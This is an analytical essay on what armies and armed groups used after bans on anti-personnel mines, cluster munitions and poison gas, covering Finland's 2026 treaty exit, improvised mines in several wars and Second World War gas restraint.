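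A regular army that gives up mines is less likely than a terrorist group to switch to something worse for civilians, though. Gaibulloev and Sandler say that terrorists moved from hijackings to bloodier attacks because they wanted headlines, and attacks with more victims get more coverage. A regular army is usually trying to hold ground, so it gains nothing from injuring more civilians, and the laws of war still limit how it may use the replacement. But if an army wants to terrorise civilians, the rise in casualties after 1973 is a fair warning of what could follow a ban.

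## What armies used in place of mines and cluster munitions

Finland's case shows what a careful army buys to replace a weapon it gives up, and what can make it want the weapon back. Unlike the hijackers of 1973, Finland had years to prepare. In 1997 it first set a date for joining the Mine Ban Treaty, and it became a member in 2012, after its army had begun buying other equipment to do the work of its mines. It left the treaty in January 2026, and the army now wants a million new mines.

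### What Finland bought

Finland owned 1,029,763 anti-personnel mines when it joined the Mine Ban Treaty, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Finland Mine Ban Policy* (2019). Nearly four-fifths were blast mines, which a person sets off by stepping on them, and the rest were stake mines. The army had not acquired any since the early 1970s. By August 2015 it had destroyed all but about 16,000, which it kept for training and research.

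The foreign ministry had estimated that destroying the mines would cost about €220,000. Between 2009 and 2016, the armed forces received an extra €200 million to replace them, according to the Finnish Parliament's Defence Committee, *Valiokunnan lausunto PuVL 4/2025 vp* (2025). That is about 900 times the estimated cost of destruction, or roughly €194 for each mine in the old stockpile.

Euromaidan Press' *Helsinki plans domestic landmine manufacturing* reports that the Finnish army acquired modernised anti-tank mines, directed fragmentation charges, night-vision devices, drones, reconnaissance equipment and rocket launchers. None of these replaces a mine by itself. Blast mines were meant to stop enemy engineers from clearing anti-tank mines by hand, and a better anti-tank mine can partly do that without them. A directed charge, which a soldier fires, can cover a path that mines would have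 closed. Night vision and drones help troops find attackers, and rocket launchers let them strike from a distance. Most of this equipment needs someone to keep watch, which makes it safer for civilians but more demanding for the army.

Finland has not fought a war since the switch, so the replacements have injured few people or none, as the old mines would have. The case is evidence about what armies buy, but it can't be used to calculate a displacement rate for casualties.

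The United States also looked for alternatives to anti-personnel mines, and said it would join the treaty by 2006 if it found suitable ones. In 2001 a committee of the National Research Council, a body that advised the US government on science, concluded that new technology could replace some but not all of the American mines by that date. The committee thought later technology might make the mines unnecessary. The US Army later fielded Spider, a networked munition that a soldier fires by remote control. But like Finland, the United States still wanted the option of using mines after paying for alternatives, and in 2025 it lifted its own ban on using them.

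### Whether the replacements failed

In 2022 the Finnish parliament's Defence Committee still thought the armed forces could manage without mines, according to an opinion quoted in a submission on Hankeikkuna (2025), the Finnish government's website for legislative projects. The committee said the forces had adapted to the treaty, had long been acquiring replacement systems and were gaining new options as technology improved. Conscripts had not trained with mines for years, and the committee expected restoring the skill to take several years.

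Three years later the government decided to leave the Ottawa Convention. The Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect* attributes the decision to the country's defence needs and Russia's war against Ukraine. A committee report from the Finnish Parliament adds that Finland must be able to respond to prolonged, large-scale warfare. Neither cites problems with the equipment bought since 2009. The Defence Forces still call that equipment vital and describe the new mines as an addition to it.

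Some supporters of withdrawal come closer to saying that the replacements fell short. Drones were part of Finland's replacement package, but the defence minister, Antti Häkkänen, said the war in Ukraine had shown that drones have not replaced traditional weapons, according to Ukrinform's *Finland plans to produce anti-personnel mines*. Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the army's inspector of engineers, said that what Ukrainians had shared about types of mine and their effects was one reason for leaving, as Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026) reports. One submission on Lausuntopalvelu.fi (2025), a Finnish consultation website, argued that everyone had known replacing mines would set back the country's defences for a long time.

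Outsiders cannot properly check these claims because the government kept its underlying studies secret. Several respondents criticised this secrecy, according to the consultation summary on Hankeikkuna. Another respondent, writing on Lausuntopalvelu.fi, complained that the draft bill mentioned new technology and rising defence budgets but gave readers no way to judge how either affected the need for mines. On this view, the government had not shown that it needed to leave the treaty.

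The most likely explanation is that the threat changed, so the replacements had to do a different job. Drones, sensors and rockets might hold off an attacker for a few weeks, but a long war uses up ammunition and exhausts the people who operate the equipment. Finland plans to spend about €100 million on a million mines, or about €100 each, and Mikkonen says that mines can last more than 50 years in storage. Their low price and long storage life matter more to a country that fears having to defend a 1,343-kilometre border for years. Equipment that seemed an adequate substitute in 2012 could therefore seem inadequate in 2025.

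### Five withdrawals and a suspension

The timing of the other withdrawals also suggests that the threat prompted them. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch. A withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, so the Baltic states left on 27 December, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. *Conventional arms control and the regulation of inhumane weapons*, from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, swaps the Finnish and Polish dates, but the Finnish foreign ministry confirms 10 January for Finland.

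Five countries that border Russia gave notice within eight weeks of one another that they would leave the treaty, and all cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. This timing suggests that the substitutes had not failed for technical reasons, because armies with different equipment would probably have found out at different times. Fear of Russia did not make departure inevitable, since Norway also borders Russia and stayed in the treaty. Lebanon joined in May 2026, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026).

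The treaty's withdrawal rules may have encouraged the five to hurry. If a state is at war when its six months' notice runs out, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war ends, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Finland* page. The rule keeps governments from dropping the ban in wartime, but it also gives a government that fears war a reason to leave while it is still at peace, especially if it will need years to build up a stockpile.

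Ukraine could not leave the treaty because it was already at war, so in July 2025 it announced a suspension instead. It argues that a state may suspend some of its obligations during an international armed conflict, according to UN News (2025). Landmine Monitor considers this unlawful, and the Swiss government decided in October 2025 to object for the same reason, according to Counter-IED Report. There are also signs that Ukraine laid new mines in 2024 and 2025, some of them apparently dropped by drones. If so, drones have been used in Ukraine to lay mines as well as to replace them.

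### How quickly Finland can rearm

The directed charges that Finland bought to replace mines can also function as mines. In January 2026 the army said that it would use them as its first mines because it already had them, and that mine training would begin with that year's first intake of conscripts. Owning this lawful substitute has shortened Finland's wait for mines, which weakens the argument by the treaty's supporters that rearming takes time. A treaty could prevent this only by restricting charges that armies are now free to own, and fewer states might then have joined.

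New mines will take longer. In January the army expected the first ones during 2027, but by October its goal was to start production in 2028. Finland has few foreign suppliers because most of the countries it buys weapons from still belong to the treaty. Mikkonen believes that about half a dozen Finnish companies could make mines, and that Poland and the Baltic states might be interested in them. The near-disappearance of the legal trade has slowed Finland down, but it has also given the country a reason to build an industry that could supply its neighbours.

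Finland must still follow the older CCW amended protocol on mines. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, explains its rules in the Lieber Institute's *Finland, Territorial Security, and Anti-personnel Mines* (2024). Ordinary detection equipment must be able to find every anti-personnel mine. Mines that an army scatters from a distance, or lays by hand outside marked areas, must destroy or deactivate themselves. No more than one in 1,000 of these may still work after 120 days. Mikkonen says that the army will know where its mines are and will be able to clear them after a war. That is more credible for ground that Finnish troops hold throughout the war than for ground that changes hands.

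Boothby also points out that Finland could have adopted substitutes set off by their victims without leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. The treaty allows anti-vehicle mines that explode when someone tampers with them. It also defines a mine as something placed under, on or near a surface, so it might not cover a weapon mounted well above the ground, or a drone that detects people and attacks them. Where a treaty leaves such gaps, full compliance is poor evidence that civilians are safer.

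### What replaced cluster munitions

Members of the cluster munitions treaty had much more to replace. Forty-two of them have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions, according to Mines Action Canada. If armies had fired them all and 5 per cent of the submunitions had failed, there would have been about 9 million duds. As with mines, most of the weapons would probably have stayed in depots, so 9 million is an upper limit at that failure rate.

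The simplest replacement is a guided rocket or shell with a unitary warhead. It is more accurate but covers a smaller area, so it suits an attack on a bridge or a command post but not one on troops spread across a field. For such targets, the US Army developed a rocket warhead that scatters more than 100,000 metal fragments instead of explosive submunitions. The fragments cover a wide area but leave nothing explosive behind unless the whole warhead fails. The Army developed it to meet the Pentagon's 2008 limit on duds, so that policy produced a substitute for submunitions in rockets before the Pentagon dropped its deadline.

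Some armies use sensor-fuzed shells against armoured vehicles. The German and the Franco-Swedish designs each release two submunitions that scan the ground for a vehicle as they fall. Germany, France and Sweden have all joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which excludes such weapons from its definition of a cluster munition. Because each shell has only two submunitions, with backup features to disable any that fail, it should leave far less danger behind than a weapon with a hundred submunitions. But these shells work only against targets the sensor can recognise, so they replace only part of what cluster munitions did.

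Finland decided it could not make this switch. It took part in the negotiations and joined the consensus that adopted the text in May 2008, but announced five months later that it would not sign. Its defence minister at the time, Jyri Häkämies, said cluster munitions were important to the credibility and autonomy of Finnish defence, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor. The military said cost and other factors made it impossible to replace the stockpile. Within a few years, Finland gave up mines, which it thought it could replace, and kept cluster munitions, which it thought it could not. This fits Rebecca Crootof's argument that a ban is more likely to succeed when armies have other means to do the same job. Finland's choices also mean that an army giving up mines could still rely on cluster munitions, which leave similar dangers behind.

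### Lithuania's exit and the supply to Ukraine

Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty on 6 March 2025, and at least 47 countries condemned the decision, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty* (2025). As far as is publicly known, Lithuania had never owned cluster munitions, so it had no stockpile to replace and is unlikely to have left because substitutes disappointed it. More probably, it wanted to be free to acquire the weapons, or to fight more easily alongside allies that have them.

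Tamar Gabelnick, director of the Cluster Munition Coalition, which campaigns for the ban, said that Lithuania's decision had already affected the Mine Ban Treaty and warned of a "wider domino effect", according to ThePrint. The timing fits her account, since the five withdrawals from the mine treaty began less than four months later. But the other four countries had never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and all five feared Russia. No other member has left the cluster munitions treaty since Lithuania did, and Vanuatu has joined.

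New users have appeared outside the treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) reports that Thailand used cluster munitions in Cambodia during a border conflict in 2025 and that Iran used them repeatedly in Israel in 2026. Someone also used them in May 2026 in the north of Mali, a member state where several forces are fighting, but investigators could not confirm who. The coalition's yearly Cluster Munition Monitor could not verify reports of use by Israel in Lebanon, by Israel or the United States in Iran, by Pakistan in Afghanistan or by Houthi forces in Israel. The confirmed users had never given up the weapon, so this is not displacement caused by the treaty, but it does show that stigma does little to restrain some states that never joined.

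UN votes give a mixed picture of that stigma. In December 2025, 138 states, including 25 that had not joined the treaty, supported the General Assembly's yearly resolution in favour of it. Only Russia and the United States voted against the resolution, the United States for the first time, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). There is also evidence that the United States plans to make the weapons again.

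The clearest shift has been in who supplies cluster munitions. Ukraine never joined the treaty banning them, but most European countries did and scrapped their stocks, so Ukraine has had to look elsewhere. The United States announced at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye. The package includes 70 missiles, and Türkiye had earlier said it would not transfer cluster munitions, according to Bianet's *Türkiye misket mühimmatı transfer etmeyeceğini açıklamıştı, Ukrayna için ABD’den izin istedi* (2026).

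Some of these supplies involve treaty members. Part of the earlier American deliveries apparently passed through Germany. A Bulgarian company is due to help with the Turkish shipment, and press reports described a Greek plan to send cluster munitions through the Czech Republic, though the transfer may never have happened. Germany, Bulgaria and the Czech Republic have all promised not to assist anyone in doing what the treaty forbids. The treaty has kept its members from using cluster munitions, but it has not reliably kept their territory and companies out of the trade. The monitor also found signs that nine non-members, including Poland and Romania, are making new cluster munitions.

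### Whether civilians were safer

The best evidence in favour of the replacements is that unitary weapons leave far fewer unexploded munitions than cluster munitions do, a benefit that does not depend on how carefully the army aims. Children made up 47 per cent of the people killed or injured by cluster munition remnants in 2023, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions new use transfers test international ban* (2024).

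The comparison is much less certain for casualties during attacks. Cluster munition casualties more than tripled in 2025 to 1,063, according to MAG's *New reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions* (2026), and attacks caused 946 of them. If unitary weapons had replaced every cluster munition and removed all the casualties from remnants, they could have caused about 12 per cent more casualties during attacks before the year's total rose. That margin is small enough that the heavier bombardment the Americans predicted could exceed it. But this calculation leaves out later casualties from duds left in 2025, and it counts many remnant casualties from much older wars, which a switch that year would not have prevented.

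Civilians made up 87 per cent of the 2025 casualties whose status was known. That share depends heavily on where armies fire, so it cannot show whether another weapon would have hurt fewer civilians. Unitary weapons can also do terrible damage in towns, and an army could destroy a neighbourhood with large bombs while complying fully with the cluster munitions treaty. SIPRI describes the effects of explosive weapons in populated areas in 2025 as particularly devastating in Gaza, Sudan and Ukraine. Ninety states have endorsed a 2022 political declaration on the problem, but it is not a ban.

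To settle the question, researchers would need to compare cluster munition attacks with attacks using replacement weapons, on similar targets in similar places, and count the people hurt at the time and in later years. There appears to be no published study that does this, or that compares minefields with the mix of equipment Finland bought. Armies have most of the records needed, including what they fired and at what, but rarely release them.

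The war in Ukraine has produced a great deal of evidence on drones, but it does not show how much harm a treaty member would do by replacing its mines with drones. Russia never joined either treaty, and it has used drones alongside mines and cluster munitions, not in place of them. Its drone attacks do show how much harm a possible substitute can do when an army uses it against civilians. UN human rights monitors reported that short-range drones killed and injured more civilians in Ukraine in January 2025 than any other weapon.

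## Whether the mine ban led armed groups to improvised mines

Finland had €200 million to spend on replacing its mines. Rebel groups have no such budget and never agreed to give up mines, so if the Mine Ban Treaty cut off their supply from factories, the obvious alternative was to make their own. Improvised mines now hurt more people than any other kind of mine. This may be because the treaty led armed groups to replace factory-made mines with improvised ones. But these groups might have made their own mines anyway, or improvised mines might hurt more people because these groups are fighting in more of the world's wars.

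### The casualty record

Landmine Monitor recorded 165,724 casualties from mines and other leftover explosives between 1999 and 2024. The yearly total was lowest in 2013, at fewer than 3,500. It reached 9,439 in 2016 and was still 6,897 in 2018, according to Humanity & Inclusion's *Landmine Monitor 2019 report*. Improvised mines caused 2,716 casualties in 2017 (Landmine Monitor 2018) and 3,789 in 2018. The 2018 figure was higher than the 2013 total for mines and leftover explosives of every kind (Landmine Monitor 2019).

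The pattern has changed since then:

| Year | All casualties | Improvised mines | Factory-made anti-personnel mines | Improvised mines' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7,093 | 2,126 | 439 | 30% |
| 2021 | 5,544 | 1,741 | 414 | 31% |
| 2022 | 4,709 | 1,517 | 628 | 32% |
| 2023 | 5,757 | 2,071 | 833 | 36% |
| 2024 | 6,279 | 2,077 | 1,540 | 33% |

Casualties from improvised mines fell by 60 per cent between 2018 and 2022, and in 2024 they were still far below their peak. Factory-made mines caused 3.5 times as many casualties in 2024 as in 2020. Myanmar probably accounts for much of that increase. Anti-personnel mines caused two-thirds of its 2,029 casualties in 2024, according to Mizzima Business Weekly's *Myanmar Records World's Highest Landmine Casualties as Conflict Intensifies, Says Landmine Monitor* (2026), and both the army and armed groups there make and use them. Between 2022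 and 2024, yearly casualties rose by 912 for factory-made mines and by 560 for improvised ones, so a switch to improvised mines cannot be the main reason for the recent rise.

Casualties rose again in 2025, to 6,929. At least 1,955 of those people died, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). MAG reports that the use of improvised mines is increasing, but most of the extra casualties were in Syria, where people were returning to land contaminated during the war. Casualties rose by 587 there and by 650 worldwide.

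These categories are imprecise. In 2024, another 761 casualties came from mines of an unspecified type. If factory-made anti-personnel mines caused nearly all of those, they caused more casualties that year than improvised mines did. Landmine Monitor also counts every victim-activated home-made device as an improvised mine, including some that only a vehicle can set off, because investigators can rarely tell the difference after an explosion.

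### Improvised mines under the treaty

The mine ban treaty also covers mines that armed groups make themselves. Dresner, in *From the Middle East to West Africa*, explains that the treaty defines an anti-personnel mine by how it goes off, not by who made it. It covers any device designed to explode when a person comes near it or touches it. In 2019 the treaty's members agreed to apply all their obligations to improvised mines, including the duties to survey, clear and report them.

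Not every government accepts this in practice. Mexico described drug cartels' "artisanal mines" in its treaty report for 2022, but a year later it said the devices in press reports fell outside the treaty. Benin, where improvised mines have killed civilians, reported no contamination from them. Governments have a reason not to report mined land, because a country that does so takes on a duty to clear it. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) says at least 25 treaty members are known or believed to have land contaminated by improvised mines.

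A group that switches from factory-made to improvised mines is therefore still using the banned weapon, and civilians gain little from the switch. A charge that a fighter sets off by command would be a genuine substitute.

### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations lead to different expectations about when and where improvised mines should spread.

| Explanation | When they should spread | Where they should spread |
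|---|---|---|
| The ban dried up the supply of factory-made mines | In the years after 1999, as members destroyed their stocks and exports stopped | Where groups used to get factory-made mines from treaty members or the arms trade |
| Armed groups had no suppliers anyway | Before and after 1999, with no clear break | Wherever a group has no government behind it, inside or outside the treaty |
| Armed groups are fighting in more wars | In surges that begin and end with particular wars | Wherever those wars are, whatever the government has signed |

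The explanations can work together, since war creates the demand for mines and a shortage of factory-made ones may lead a group to make its own. The ban's effect is also hard to separate from that of a general lack of suppliers, because the group cannot buy mines in either case. To separate them, we would need to know whether someone would have sold the group mines if there had been no treaty. Landmine Monitor's figures alone are not enough to settle this, because they begin in 1999, the year the treaty took effect.

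### Colombia, Afghanistan and Iraq

Colombia and Afghanistan have had the most casualties from improvised mines, but at different times. Between 1999 and 2018, Landmine Monitor recorded 10,428 in Colombia and 8,422 in Afghanistan. Colombia averaged about 520 a year but had only 150 in 2018, so its worst years must have come earlier. In Afghanistan, nearly a third of the casualties (2,679) came in 2017 and 2018.

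Colombia and Afghanistan both belong to the treaty, and the same fall in the world supply of mines affected both. Casualties followed the course of each country's war, whereas they should have risen at roughly the same time in both if the fall in supply had been the main cause. Colombia's largest guerrilla army, the FARC, made peace in 2016. Afghanistan's war ended in 2021, and in 2024 mines and leftover explosives of all kinds hurt 624 people there, compared with 1,586 hurt by improvised mines alone in 2018. Afghanistan accounts for more than half of the worldwide fall in casualties from improvised mines between those two years. The ban was no weaker in 2024 than in 2018, so it cannot explain the fall in casualties.

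Colombia's early casualties are the best evidence that the ban had an effect, because they came in the years when exports and stockpiles were shrinking. But the other explanations fit them equally well. The guerrillas were fighting their own government, so it would not have supplied them with mines, and the war was intense. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether the guerrillas were buying factory-made mines in the early 1990s and later could not.

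Mine use in Colombia is rising again. The government's database lists 1,007 incidents in 2024, 13 per cent more than in 2023. It lists 788 in the first seven months of 2025, a monthly rate about a third higher than in 2024. FARC dissidents were responsible for about 70 per cent of the 2024 incidents. The growth of groups that reject the peace agreement might explain the increase, but no change in the supply of factory-made mines in those two years would.

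In Iraq, improvised mines are closely linked to Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of the country in 2014. Dresner says that MAG began dealing with these devices in the Middle East in 2016 and that Iraq is now recovering from the war. Improvised mines hurt 129 people there in 2018, and mines and leftover explosives of all kinds hurt 166 in 2024. Islamic State was founded long after the treaty, so the treaty can at most have kept it from finding a supply of factory-made mines, not taken away one it already had.

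### The Sahel

In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, improvised mines spread almost twenty years after the treaty took effect. Incidents with home-made bombs rose sharply in central Mali from 2017, and Landmine Monitor has recorded casualties from improvised mines in Niger every year since 2018. In 2024, mines and leftover explosives hurt 268 people in Mali, 275 in Nigeria and 224 in Burkina Faso, and improvised mines were the main cause in all three. All four countries are treaty members. The main users are jihadist groups, including JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate that has spread the use of these mines to Benin and Togo. One of its devices reportedly killed a refugee family of five travelling by donkey cart in northern Togo.

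This delay is hard to reconcile with the idea that the ban drove groups to improvise. Many countries in the region had never had to deal with mines before, as Dresner points out, so there was probably little use of factory-made mines for the treaty to displace. She attributes the growing use of home-made bombs to armed groups passing on technology and tactics from other regions. If she is right, the change around 2017 came from local groups learning a method that fighters in the Middle East had already tested.

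New defences, not the treaty, led armed groups in Burkina Faso to change weapons. The groups had been using remote-controlled bombs. When the defences blocked the signals, they turned to devices that the victim sets off, which they have used since 2018. Improvised mines and other home-made bombs have now caused more than 1,600 casualties in the country. As with the embassy walls that may have turned sieges into assassinations, protecting one group seems to have put others in more danger. Soldiers in convoys were safer from remote-controlled bombs, but anyone who used the road afterwards could set off the new devices.

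The Wagner Group, a Russian military company, may also be laying such devices in the region. Reports have blamed it for deaths and injuries from victim-activated devices in Mali and the Central African Republic. If those reports are correct, a shortage of factory-made mines is probably not the only reason for using home-made ones, because Russia makes mines in large numbers.

### Myanmar and its neighbours

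Armed groups lay improvised mines in Myanmar, India and Pakistan. None of these countries has joined the treaty, and all three are on Landmine Monitor's list of countries that make mines or have not promised to stop. This suggests that armed groups don't improvise mines only because the ban emptied nearby stockpiles.

In Myanmar, Landmine Monitor has documented mine use by ethnic armed groups for more than 25 years, so the practice is at least as old as the treaty. The number of casualties depends on the war. The army seized power in February 2021, and hundreds of new resistance groups formed. Casualties from mines and leftover explosives rose from 545 in 2022 to 1,003 in 2023 and 2,029 in 2024, then fell slightly to 1,891 in 2025, according to ABC News. Many of the resistance groups' devices are roadside bombs that a fighter sets off, but some are set off by the victim. In 2024, victim-activated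 devices killed or injured dozens of people who collect rubbish for a living in Myanmar's towns.

Maoist insurgents in India have hurt civilians with improvised mines every year since 2009. In Pakistan, a local partner of the campaign against mines counted five incidents with anti-personnel mines in 2022, 22 in 2023 and 43 in 2024, and attributed the rise to growing insurgent activity. These two countries provide the strongest support for the view that armed groups improvise mines because they have no suppliers. Even where a state makes mines, the rebels fighting it can rarely get them except by capture.

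The ban could still have had an effect, because the treaty reduced exports everywhere, including to buyers in countries that never signed. Without it, a foreign government or a smuggler might have sold factory-made mines to Myanmar's rebels or India's Maoists. But for the ban to explain why these groups improvised, many groups in very different wars would all have to have lost willing sellers because of the treaty.

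### Pledges and restraint

Some armed groups have promised to stop using mines altogether. Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation, invites them to sign a Deed of Commitment, which bans anti-personnel mines completely and commits signatories to cooperate in clearing them. Landmine Monitor counts at least 70 groups that have promised since 1997 to stop using mines, 48 of them by signing the deed. Most of the others made their own declarations, and two made the promise in peace agreements in Colombia and Nepal. No group made a new pledge between January 2024 and October 2025.

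Fewer than 70 groups are still bound by a pledge, because some have split, disappeared or joined governments. When a group splits, the faction that wants to keep fighting may not feel bound by the old leaders' promise, as the FARC dissidents show. Pledges can also fail when the political conditions that produced them change. In 2015 eight armed groups in Myanmar signed a ceasefire that included a promise to stop planting mines, but the promise seems to have had no effect since the coup.

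Armed groups that sign the deed agree to let Geneva Call monitor them, including through visits and inspections. Visits require the group's cooperation and reasonably safe roads, so they are hardest to arrange where fighting is heaviest and groups are most tempted to lay mines. Landmine Monitor provides some outside scrutiny but does not send researchers into war zones. It relies heavily on published information, and battlefield reports often don't establish who laid a mine or how it went off.

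A count of signatures does not show what the signatories used instead. The deed bans victim-activated devices, so a group that keeps its word can still defend a road with charges that its fighters set off by command. That displacement would be fairly benign, because these charges are more discriminating. But once an army can block the signal that sets them off, the group has a military reason to return to victim-activated devices, as groups in Burkina Faso evidently did. A group that has signed the deed may still refuse to use them.

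Armed groups also have their own reasons to avoid mines, which endanger the side that lays them. Restraint should therefore be most common among groups that live alongside the people they claim to represent and move over the same ground. When a mine kills a villager, such a group loses food, recruits and information, whether or not it has signed an agreement not to use mines.

The conduct of some groups fits this reasoning. India's Maoists have warned people about mined areas and admitted responsibility when a mine killed a villager. In January 2025 the Karen National Liberation Army, an ethnic armed group in eastern Myanmar, mined a road after warning villagers. One Buddhist monk died there and another was injured. Concern for local support may therefore lead a group to limit the harm without giving up the weapon, though a warning only helps people who hear it. Islamic State showed much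 less restraint. According to UrduPoint's *Record Number Of IED Casualties Last Year*, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch said in 2019 that the stigma against mines had spread to many armed groups. He singled out Islamic State among those that had gone against the trend.

Pledges are therefore weak evidence that the deed changes behaviour. As with states that join a treaty, the groups that sign may be those that need mines least or depend most on local goodwill, and some would have avoided mines anyway. But if even a few of the 48 signatories gave up mines because of the deed, the campaign against mines prevented some improvised-mine casualties, though it may also have caused others.

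### How much of the rise the ban caused

The ban probably caused little of the rise in casualties from improvised mines. The largest increase came in the late 2010s, long after most of the trade in factory-made mines had ended, and it was concentrated in a few wars. In 2018, Afghanistan and Syria had 2,662 of the 3,789 casualties (70 per cent). Syria has never joined the treaty. Casualties in Afghanistan fell when the fighting there ended. The course of the wars can explain both the surge and the decline, but the ban cannot, because it stayed much the same throughout.

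The ban may have had more influence on the kind of mine that injured people. Suppose that without the treaty a rebel group would have bought 100 factory-made mines, which would have injured 40 people. The treaty stops it from buying any, so it makes 60 improvised mines, which injure 30. The ban has prevented 40 casualties and added 30, so the displacement rate is 0.75 and ten fewer people are hurt. If the group would have had no supplier even without the treaty, it would have made the same 60 mines anyway, and the ban would have neither prevented nor added any harm. Landmine Monitor would record 30 casualties from improvised mines in both examples.

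The ban backfired only if improvised mines injured more people than the factory-made mines they replaced would have. That could happen if groups that make their own mines lay more of them or put them on busier roads. There is no good evidence either way, partly because most Sahel countries lack basic figures on casualties from improvised mines. Security forces collect much of the information there, and they are usually more interested in finding the bomb-makers than in recording how each device went off.

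The treaty also reduces the supply of material for improvised mines. Dresner warns that armed groups can take explosives and parts from old minefields. Treaty members remove such material when they clear minefields and destroy stockpiles. This effect could outweigh any increase in improvised mines caused by the ban, but nobody has measured it.

The return of mine production in Europe may eventually provide a better test. If factory-made mines leak out of new stockpiles, and armed groups that can get them stop making their own, that would suggest the ban had kept those groups making improvised mines. If the groups use both, as fighters in Myanmar do, the treaty will have been preventing harm that improvised mines did not fully replace.

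## What took the place of poison gas

Syria's government gave up its declared stock of chemical weapons and then went on attacking towns with improvised chlorine bombs, a parallel to improvised mines. The longer record is more favourable to the ban on gas than Syria, where it changed little except the poison. In the First World War, armies fired as many as 66 million gas shells, and gas affected more than a million soldiers, according to Watts. He cites a count that found chemical weapons in only six of the hundreds of wars fought in the twentieth century.

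The prediction that something worse would replace gas is as old as the Geneva Protocol. When the US Senate considered ratifying it, Senator David Reed argued that the ban would compel American troops to blow up, bayonet or machine-gun enemies whom gas would only have blinded for an hour or so. He had in mind a war against "the next savage race", a phrase Price and Tannenwald quote in *Norms and Deterrence*. Charles Dunlap made much the same argument about lasers some ninety years later. The Second World War was the first large test of the prediction about gas.

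### Why armies held gas back

American, British and German forces all prepared for gas warfare after 1939, but none used it in battle. Japan used gas against China, which could not retaliate with gas, but not against the United States. In *The Chemical Warfare Service*, the US Army's official history of its chemical branch overseas, Kleber and Birdsell (1966) give different reasons for each country's restraint.

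Hitler personally disliked gas, and early in the war German armies were advancing so fast that using gas would have slowed them down. By the time they were on the defensive and gas could have been useful, Allied bombers could retaliate against German cities. German leaders also overestimated the Allies' stocks and apparently assumed that the Allies had discovered new gases too, but the Allies learned about German nerve agents only when they captured some at the end of the war. Britain had ratified the Geneva Protocol and feared for its own cities. Japan lacked the shipping to supply a gas war, and its civilians had little protection.

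President Roosevelt said twice that the United States would use gas only in retaliation. His generals did not object, because few of them had any faith in gas. They also had little to retaliate with. American forces in the south-west Pacific held enough gas for five days of operations.

Fear of retaliation explains a good deal of this restraint, but Price and Tannenwald point out that governments also feared fire raids on their cities and submarine attacks on their shipping, and that fear prevented neither. They think gas was different because decades of condemnation had marked it as a weapon that a country might choose not to use. Condemnation had also kept armies from making gas a normal part of their equipment and training, so their lack of preparation was partly a result of stigma.

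Some of that stigma was accidental. After 1918 the American and British chemical industries wanted protective tariffs, and the armies' gas departments wanted to survive, so both exaggerated what gas would do in the next war. Opponents of gas repeated the same frightening claims, and the exaggerations strengthened the case for a ban. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon, but the American secretary of state pushed through a complete prohibition. The resulting treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis for the Geneva Protocol.

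Armies' own habits may matter as much as public opinion. Legro, in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, argues that a limit tends to fail when a service has built its way of fighting around the weapon. In World War II, the limits on submarine warfare and on bombing cities collapsed, while the limit on gas held. Few commanders had built their plans around gas, so armies gave up little by not using it. This is close to the view that states ban only weapons they can replace.

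The fighting on the Pacific islands is the best test of whether stigma restrained the use of gas, because by 1945 Japan could do little to retaliate. Price and Tannenwald say that gas would have been enormously effective against soldiers in caves and tunnels. Kleber and Birdsell report that the Americans considered using it after a series of costly victories, but the war ended before they acted. Gas stocks in the central Pacific would have covered only an area about the size of Iwo Jima. So stigma probably delayed the decision, but it is uncertain whether it would have kept the Americans from using gas in an invasion of Japan.

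*Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) analyses a 1944 survey of American enlisted men in Hawaii. Of those asked, 24 per cent favoured using gas first against Japan, and another 67 per cent favoured using it only in retaliation. Most therefore accepted the limit on first use, even in a total war against an enemy that had gassed others, but few rejected gas altogether. Soldiers exposed to tear gas in training were less willing to use chemical weapons.

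Since 1918, the stronger side has often been the one to use gas. Italy used it in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China, and neither Ethiopia nor China had gas to use in return. Italy justified its use by saying that Ethiopia was not a civilised nation. These cases are evidence against the idea that gas is a weapon of the weak. A ban that held would have protected weaker parties that could not retaliate.

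### Whether fire did the work of gas

The US Chemical Warfare Service had prepared for a gas war that did not come, and the people, money and equipment it had set aside for gas moved to other means of fighting. Its heavy mortar, designed to fire gas and smoke, became one of the infantry's favourite weapons once it had high-explosive shells. Kleber and Birdsell write that smoke, flame and incendiary weapons "eventually eclipsed the gas mission". Units meant to clean up after gas attacks ran showers for the troops instead.

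It is less clear that the harm moved with them. In the Pacific, flamethrowers reached defenders whom shells and bullets could not, as gas might have done. Watts calls gas and germs "far inferior to portable incendiaries" for this purpose. They can also get into a bunker, but they cost more, take longer to work, linger afterwards and may drift back over the attacker's own troops. If he is right, the Americans would have used flamethrowers on the caves even if gas had been lawful and respectable, and the harm from flamethrowers was not displaced from gas.

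The timing supports him. *Beyond the burn* (Van Wyck, 2020) reports that the US secretary of war ordered work on a flamethrower in July 1940, after hearing that European armies were using them. That was well before anyone knew whether there would be a gas war. If flamethrowers had generally replaced gas, armies should also have relied on them wherever they held gas back, but flamethrowers contributed little against Germany, where open ground exposed the men carrying them.

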